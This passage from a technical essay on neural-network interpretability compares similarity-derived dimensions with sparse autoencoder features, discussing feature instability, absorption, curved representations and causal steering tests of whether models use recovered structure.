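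A researcher should compare recovered dimensions with SAE features taken from the same context. If the model judged the bare word "shovel" but the SAE features come from sentences about yellow shovels, the researcher could miss a real match.

### Different training runs find different features

An SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to break up a network's activations, but not a complete list of what the network uses.

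Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual SAE features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and 64 active at a time. They counted two features from different runs as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

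A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A rotation of that size gave a dog equal weights on "animal" and "tool" in the earlier example. Most matches may be much closer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold on other models, and the matched features were active on nearly the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90.

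The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, Lim and colleagues counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in both of two other runs. The stable share was 64% with 64 features active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256, where most features almost never became active.

Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had 76% to 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. In the main type of SAE, about 8% of features were still unstable after training on ten times the usual amount of data.

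Gerasimov and colleagues think that unstable features often come from an arbitrary choice of axes. In a simulation, they placed 20 features in a single plane and let 80 others point in general directions. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently in each run. The same freedom to rotate the axes makes the dimensions from similarity data ambiguous.

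In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied similar regions, but these regions covered roughly 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies there narrows down its direction only a little. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

A feature with an understandable label may not be real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable across runs, but automatic explanations of the features could still get high scores. A researcher who finds an SAE feature called "animal" should therefore check that it recurs across runs before using it to test a recovered dimension. One option is to pool the features from several runs and keep those that recur most often, which Gerasimov and colleagues did with almost no loss of accuracy.

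### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature that recurs in every run can divide the items misleadingly, because SAEs are trained to keep few features active. If every dog has both the "animal" and "dog" features, the SAE can represent dogs with one combined direction and use "animal" only for other animals. This lowers an L1 penalty for the same reason that merging dimensions does in SPoSE.

The "animal" feature then does not activate for dogs, although every dog is an animal. Researchers call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. A recovered "animal" dimension with high weights on dogs would be correct even though it disagreed with the SAE.

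Features can also split. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Patrick Leask and others showing that an SAE's features depend on how many it can use. A small SAE might have one feature for animals, while a larger one has separate features for mammals, birds and fish, and neither set is necessarily the correct one.

Some SAEs learn broad and narrow features together to reduce absorption. The Gemma 3 SAEs in *Beyond a Bag of Features* are of this kind, but they still lost features when an adjective was added, much as the other SAEs did. Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption explains at most part of that loss.

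Many features may not stand for a concept. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were closely tied to a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The exact share depends on the cut-offs they chose, and their test could miss a feature for something broader than a few words. Even so, it would be a mistake to expect every SAE feature to have a counterpart among dimensions recovered from similarity judgements.

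### Features that form curves

Some properties don't fit the description of a feature used so far, as a single direction that is more or less active. For example, the years of the twentieth century have an order, and the months form a cycle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats such a property as a set of values with distances between them, which a network can represent as a curve or loop through several dimensions.

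A curve can make similarities misleading for distant items. Suppose that a network represents four decades as follows:

- 1900s: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- 1910s: (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- 1920s: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- 1930s: (0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

Neighbouring decades have a cosine of 0.5, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0. The 1900s are therefore as different from the 1920s as from the 1930s when measured by cosine. Counting steps from neighbour to neighbour puts the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s at the correct distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the 1900s.

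Modell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the cosine falls with the difference between two values in a consistent way, at least for nearby values, then distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the property. They estimate distance along the curve by linking each item to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two items.

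In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), based on GPT-2's release in 2019, gave a correlation of 0.99 between the two kinds of distance. The researchers chose this scale after even spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors, a circle gave a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for a circle of colours was weaker.

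With this method, one false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can distort many of the distances, and the researchers often had to remove such links by hand. They also had to guess the right set of values in advance, which is easy for years but hard for emotions.

Both the fitted dimensions and the SAE features may divide a curve into pieces. Non-negative dimensions fitted to the four decades could each cover one or two decades, with no dimension for the year itself. Modell and colleagues suspect that SAEs place many directions along a curve, and that this explains much of the splitting. If the two methods divide the curve in different places, their results will disagree even though both have found it.

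The shape of a curve may also reflect text in general more than one particular model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this pattern produces a circle in simpler word-embedding models, and their predictions also match large language models. At moderate numbers of dimensions, the circle remains even when the sentences in which two months occur together are removed. We should therefore expect to find the circle in the similarity judgements of almost any model trained on text.

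### Features in clusters

Related features also tend to have similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, first by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, then by the cosines between their directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, formed a region of their own.

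If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" are close because the two are related, their overlap in the dot product is useful information about similarity rather than interference. Counting only the features that two words share ignores this information. That may be one reason cosines recovered human categories slightly better than SAE overlap did, although Bolik and colleagues didn't test it.

Crowding may even be a sign of a reliable feature. Lim and colleagues found that if one picks a stable and an unstable feature at random, the stable one has closer neighbours about 82% of the time. They had expected isolated features to recur most often, since a crowded region leaves more ways to choose directions.

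Some strong directions have little to do with meaning. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, the strongest direction mostly reflected word length. As a result, the direction from "Switzerland" to its capital, "Bern", did not match the direction from "Austria" to "Vienna". Li and colleagues used the known relations between words to remove such directions, and the pairs then matched much better. Without this step, a researcher who computes similarities from an early layer could recover a category of long words.

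### When a dimension has no matching feature

A recovered dimension can fail to match any SAE feature because the dimension is wrong, because the SAE is wrong, or because they divide the same information differently. Correlating the dimension with one feature at a time can't distinguish these cases. Suppose six of 12 items are animals: two mammals, two birds and two fish. An "animal" dimension correlates at only 0.45 with each of the "mammal", "bird" and "fish" features, but the sum of the three features matches it perfectly.

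It is better to predict the dimension twice, once from the whole hidden state and once from a small group of SAE features, and to test both predictions on items not used for fitting.

| Hidden state predicts the dimension | A few SAE features predict it | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, one is enough | Both methods found the same property |
| Yes | Yes, but only together | The SAE split the property, or the dimension merged several |
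| Yes | No | The SAE missed the property or spread it over many features |
| No | No | The dimension comes from the fitting method, from another layer, or from a property encoded as a curve |

The case in the second row is the hardest to resolve. Repeating the comparison with SAEs of different sizes can help. If a smaller SAE has one feature that matches the dimension, the larger one has probably split that feature. If no SAE has such a feature, the dimension may be a mixture, and refitting it with more similarity judgements within the group could separate its parts.

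Matches also need checking, because with 16,384 features and only 100 items, the best correlation would be about 0.4 by chance alone, and sparse features can push it higher. The researcher should therefore choose the matching feature on one half of the items and measure the correlation on the other half, as Mahner and colleagues did when they compared dimensions across runs. Repeating this with SAEs from several training runs would also show whether the match depends on a particular random initialization.

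## Does the network use the structure that was recovered?

A network can encode a property that its later computations don't use, like the stripes in the zebra example. It can also depend on a property that hardly affects its similarity judgements.

### Colours that the output ignores

Suppose a network sees four objects and has a hidden state of two numbers. The first number is 10 for red and −10 for blue. The second is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The output is the second number, so it depends on shape and not on colour.

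| | Hidden state | Dot product with red square | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (10, 1) | 101 | 1 |
| Red circle | (10, −1) | 99 | −1 |
| Blue square | (−10, 1) | −99 | 1 |
| Blue circle | (−10, −1) | −101 | −1 |

Any three of these objects include two of the same colour, and those two always have the highest dot product, so the odd one out is always the object of the other colour. A researcher would recover the categories "red" and "blue" and find no sign of shape, even though the output depends only on shape.

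The exact dot products reflect shape only slightly, in the difference between 99 and 101. Odd-one-out choices discard this difference, and a little noise would hide it in graded similarities.

### The same outputs from different similarities

Two networks can also compute the same function and have different similarities. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, and the second turns h into an output y = W₂h. Take any matrix Q that has an inverse, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same:

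y = W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The dot product between the hidden states of two inputs x and x′ was xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′. It is now

xᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁x′

As before, a rotation leaves the similarities unchanged, but most other choices of Q change them.

For the coloured shapes, let Q divide the first number by 10 and multiply the second by 10. The red square becomes (1, 10), the red circle (1, −10) and the blue square (−1, 10). The second layer now multiplies the second number by 0.1, so every output is unchanged. But the red square's dot product is now −99 with the red circle and 99 with the blue square, so the recovered categories are squares and circles.

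Similarities don't determine the function the network computes either. If the second layer of the original network used the first number instead of the second, the network would output colour, but the similarities between hidden states would stay the same.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. In one task, the network had to give each item's place in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task while the items' hidden states formed the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix had a clear structure that didn't match the hierarchy.

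They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

This freedom makes RSA hard to interpret. When Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift among equally good solutions, the RSA correlations between networks could rise and fall unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

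A similarity matrix can also stay nearly the same while the units that produce it reorganise. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) trained a small image network on digits, with an added training term that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. RSA scores stayed above 0.93 up to a moderate strength of this term, even though the units were already forming more distinct groups.

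### When similarity and function are tied again

The similarities do reflect the task if the network solves it with hidden states and output weights that are as small as possible. If X is the table of all training inputs, the quantity to minimise is

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The first term is the total squared length of the hidden states, and the second is the sum of the squared output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest possible sum of these two terms have the same similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden states.

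Minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² instead also gives a unique similarity matrix, but one that mixes the structure of the task with similarities between the inputs.

The coloured shapes show why small hidden states help. If the hidden state holds a times colour and b times shape, the output weight on shape must be 1/b. Over the four objects, the total is

4(a² + b²) + 1/b²

The total is 405 for the original network, where a = 10 and b = 1. The smallest possible total is 4, where a = 0 and b = 0.71. Colour adds to the total without helping the output, so the best solution drops it, and only shape affects the similarities.

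Random noise in the weights favours these solutions, because the expected error then grows with the total. Noise in the inputs doesn't favour them, and neither does the need to perform well on new data. High test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network's similarities reflect its task.

Ordinary training may still favour small solutions. The digit network started from small weights, and before the researchers altered it, its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a tendency rather than a general principle, and their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. Even a unique similarity matrix doesn't identify the dimensions, because rotating the hidden states leaves the matrix unchanged.

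### Strongly and weakly encoded features

The factor of 10 in the example was arbitrary, but trained networks can have large imbalances too. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each property had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

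*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiments, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard one explained only about 5%. The outputs depended equally on both properties, so the variance a property explained was a poor guide to its importance.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy property first. Teaching them the hard one first narrowed the gap. Another factor is that there are more ways to compute the hard property, which can spread its encoding over more directions. Frequency also matters, since a property present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

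The imbalance made the RSA results misleading. Networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Related comparisons showed much the same pattern with cosine distances instead of straight-line distances.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably have the same bias toward strongly encoded features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs are trained to reconstruct the hidden states, which favours features with high variance. A recovered dimension and an SAE feature could therefore match because both methods find what is strongly encoded, and both could miss the same weakly encoded feature.

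There is also no simple rule for correcting the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly. ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers, encoded shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour most easily. ResNets encoded colour and texture more strongly than shape when each image had three objects and the networks were trained on a different set of questions.

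The researchers also tested whether one of the networks used the two properties of the lists. They calculated the difference between the typical hidden states for lists with and without a property, then added multiples of this difference to the hidden states or subtracted them. This flipped the network's answer about that property for every list. Its answers about the other property didn't change, except after extremely large changes along the hard property's direction. Flipping the hard property's answer took a smaller change than flipping the easy one's, because the hidden states for its two answers were closer together.

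This is strong evidence that the network used both properties, but the researchers knew in advance what to look for. Someone who started from similarity judgements might well have found the easy property, confirmed that the network used it and never noticed the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about causal tests in general, which can confirm a feature's role but don't reveal features the researcher has missed.

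They also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system uses information that is designed to be hard to read from its internal states. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so it mainly shows what is possible in principle.

### A sufficient causal test

Suppose that a language model's odd-one-out choices yield an "animal-related" dimension. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher could take these steps:

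1. Find a direction in the hidden states for the dimension, for instance by subtracting the average hidden state of items with low weights from that of items with high weights. Check on new items that position along this direction predicts the weight.
2. Calculate which odd-one-out choices should change without the dimension, and record these predictions.
3. Remove or strengthen the direction while the model answers the questions.
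4. Compare the changes with the predictions, including the choices that should stay the same.
5. Test tasks that depend on the property but don't ask about similarity, such as whether a wolf needs food.
6. Repeat the test with other directions that change the hidden states by the same amount.

The predictions for step 2 come from the fitted dimensions. Suppose the similarity is 3 for dog and wolf, 2 for dog and leash, and 0 for wolf and leash. Under the softmax formula, the model should pair the dog with the wolf in 71% of cases. If "animal-related" contributes 2 to the similarity of dog and wolf and nothing to the other pairs, deleting it lowers that similarity to 1 and the probability to 24%. The dog and the leash then become the most likely pair. For spoon, fork and dog, the deletion should change nothing, as long as the spoon and the fork have a weight of zero on the dimension.

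Mahner and colleagues did not go beyond this kind of calculation for VGG-16. When they edited photographs, they changed the network's input rather than one direction inside the network.

For step 3, let v be the direction, scaled to length 1. The following formulas remove and strengthen it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

h′ = h + αv

The constant α sets how much to add. In the original network for coloured shapes, removing the colour direction changes the red square from (10, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Removing the shape direction instead gives (10, 0), and the output falls to 0.

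Setting a value to zero can cause damage unrelated to the property, because zero may lie outside the normal range. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by replacing the activations of selected units with their activations from another run of the model. For a direction, one could similarly replace h · v with its value for a different item.

The same study measured the effects only on tasks other than the one used to find the units, since an effect on the original task would be trivial. Step 5 has a similar purpose. If the direction changes similarity judgements but not answers about what animals eat or whether they breathe, it may affect only how the model handles similarity questions.

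Removing a random direction from the hidden state is a weak control because it changes almost nothing. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the part along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the state's length, so almost any direction that the hidden states vary along would look important by comparison. A fairer control makes an equally large change, either along a random direction or along another recovered dimension. Changing another recovered dimension should affect different triplets.

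*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses such controls, including a random direction, the direction for a different task, and the original direction rescaled to match the change that a prompt produces.

A direction can also affect the form of an answer instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this on multiple-choice questions by keeping the intervention fixed and changing which letter stands for which answer. On NormBank, a data set about social norms, the intervention's effect followed the original letter more than the meaning under all five relabellings. On another data set, Social Chemistry 101, meaning mattered more. In the odd-one-out task, asking each question in all six orders would show whether a direction just favours one position.

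A model may still use a property even if removing the corresponding direction has no effect. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a case with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The networks had to judge motion or colour, and regression found a direction for each, with an R² of 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour. But removing either direction at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

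The task can't be solved without information about motion and colour, so the networks must have used other directions, either alongside the one that was removed or instead of it. The result is evidence against the importance of that one direction, but it doesn't show that the property is unimportant. A researcher who removes one direction and finds no effect should therefore try removing several together before concluding that the network ignores the property.

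A large effect can mislead too. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one feature may overwhelm others that also contribute, making that feature look like the only cause. Keeping the change within the feature's natural range reduces this risk.

The eight language models for which Schiekiera and colleagues correlated judgements with hidden states would be good candidates for this test because their weights are public. If the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, it should be one that recurs across training runs.

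### Steering a model between size and kind

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues carried out part of such a test in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025). They used 46 round objects, 25 human-made and 21 fruits or vegetables. The two groups had a similar range of sizes, so size and kind were unrelated. The task was to judge which of two objects was more similar to a third, either in size or in kind.

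They tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model, and compared a plain instruction to judge by size or kind with three ways of changing the hidden states:

- **Task vectors.** They copied the hidden state at the end of a prompt with 14 solved examples into a prompt without examples.
- **Difference vectors.** They subtracted the hidden state after examples about kind from the one after examples about size, or the reverse, and added the result.
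- **SAE features.** They found the feature that was most active on average in prompts about size or kind, and strengthened it. Only one of the models had a suitable SAE.

Each method produced about 2,400 judgements. Prompting gave more correct answers than the interventions did, for both size and kind. Strengthening an SAE feature worked better than the other two interventions for size, but not for kind.

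The researchers also turned the judgements into two-dimensional maps and compared them with maps from human judgements. For kind, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.82 with a plain instruction and 0.26 to 0.66 with difference vectors. For size, prompting had no clear advantage. In the model with an SAE, the map from the strengthened size feature matched the human one about as well as the map from prompting did (0.56 and 0.54).

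When the three models were not told what to compare, their maps all matched the human maps for kind better than the human maps for size. This default could explain why size is harder to recover from ordinary similarity judgements, even if a model represents how large the objects are.

These experiments show that changing hidden states can shift similarity judgements, but none of them tests a recovered dimension. The directions came from examples of the two tasks, so they may encode an instruction to compare sizes, rather than the size of any particular object. Studdiford and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random directions, so we can't tell how much of the shift depends on the directions they chose. The weaker results for interventions could mean that the models don't use these directions much, or that the methods for finding them were poor.

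A closer test would start with neutral judgements, recover a size dimension from them and change how large the model represents one object to be. If the model then treated an orange as larger, it should pair the orange with a basketball more often when judging by size, and give a larger answer when asked for the orange's diameter. Its judgements about kind should stay the same.

### Similar languages and better transfer

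Another approach is to ask whether models with a certain similarity structure perform better. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, compared how 12 language models represent 38 Indo-European languages. For each language, they passed 7,500 sentences through a model and recorded the distribution of its hidden states. They then measured how much these distributions differed between languages and used average linkage to build a tree.

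The trees broadly matched a reference tree based on related words in the languages. One model separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages well, but it paired Greek with Welsh. The models generally grouped Hindi with Urdu despite their different scripts, so writing alone didn't determine the groupings.

For eight of the models, the researchers compared the trees with accuracy on XNLI, which tests how well skills transfer across many languages. The model must tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models whose trees were more accurate by two measures also scored higher on XNLI, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.79. For a third measure, which requires small groups of languages to match exactly, the correlation was 0.38 and not statistically significant.

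With only eight models, a rank correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97. Training on many languages could also explain the correlation. Models trained this way had more accurate trees than similar models trained mainly on English, and such training should improve accuracy on XNLI too. Tree accuracy and XNLI accuracy could therefore rise together even if the models never used the similarities between languages.

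Comparing pairs of languages within one model would be more informative because it would hold the model's overall quality constant. If the model uses the similarities, training it on a task in one language should help most in the languages whose hidden states are closest to that language's, even after accounting for shared vocabulary and the amount of training text. Moving one language's hidden states closer to another's and measuring the effect on transfer would directly test whether this closeness causes better transfer.

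### Training a model on human dimensions

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* instead tried to teach models a recovered structure, the 66 SPoSE dimensions derived from human choices about the THINGS objects. For each triplet, the dimension whose removal most changed the predicted probability of the human choice was identified. A language model then wrote an explanation of the choice based on that dimension, and other models were trained to produce both the explanation and the choice.

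The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, matched human choices on 453,642 new triplets. According to the study, the upper limit on this match rate is about 69%.

| Model size | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

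Training helped all three models, but the largest gained less than one percentage point over reasoning without training. The effects on other abilities were mixed. On two tests of questions about images, the largest model improved from 53.2% to 57.6% on MMMU but fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on MMBench. The smallest model's hidden states also became more similar to brain activity in people looking at photographs.

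The training shows that models can learn to make choices more like people's. It doesn't show that they already used the 66 dimensions, because a model could acquire a new way of choosing during training. The changes in the hidden states could also reflect something learned during training.

One result suggests that the untrained model couldn't readily use the dimensions. When the researchers told the 4-billion-parameter model which dimension best explained the human choice, its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. But this is weak evidence about the model's internal structure, because a model may use a property automatically and still respond badly to an explicit instruction about it.

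It is also unclear how much the dimensions contributed to the gains, because the training data included the human choices. Training another copy on the same choices, but with explanations based on randomly chosen dimensions, would separate the effect of the dimensions from that of the choices.

If a trained model writes "both are metallic" before choosing two objects, a researcher could replace "metallic" with another property and see whether the choice changes. To find out whether the model already used such a dimension before training, the researcher would have to intervene on the untrained model's hidden states.
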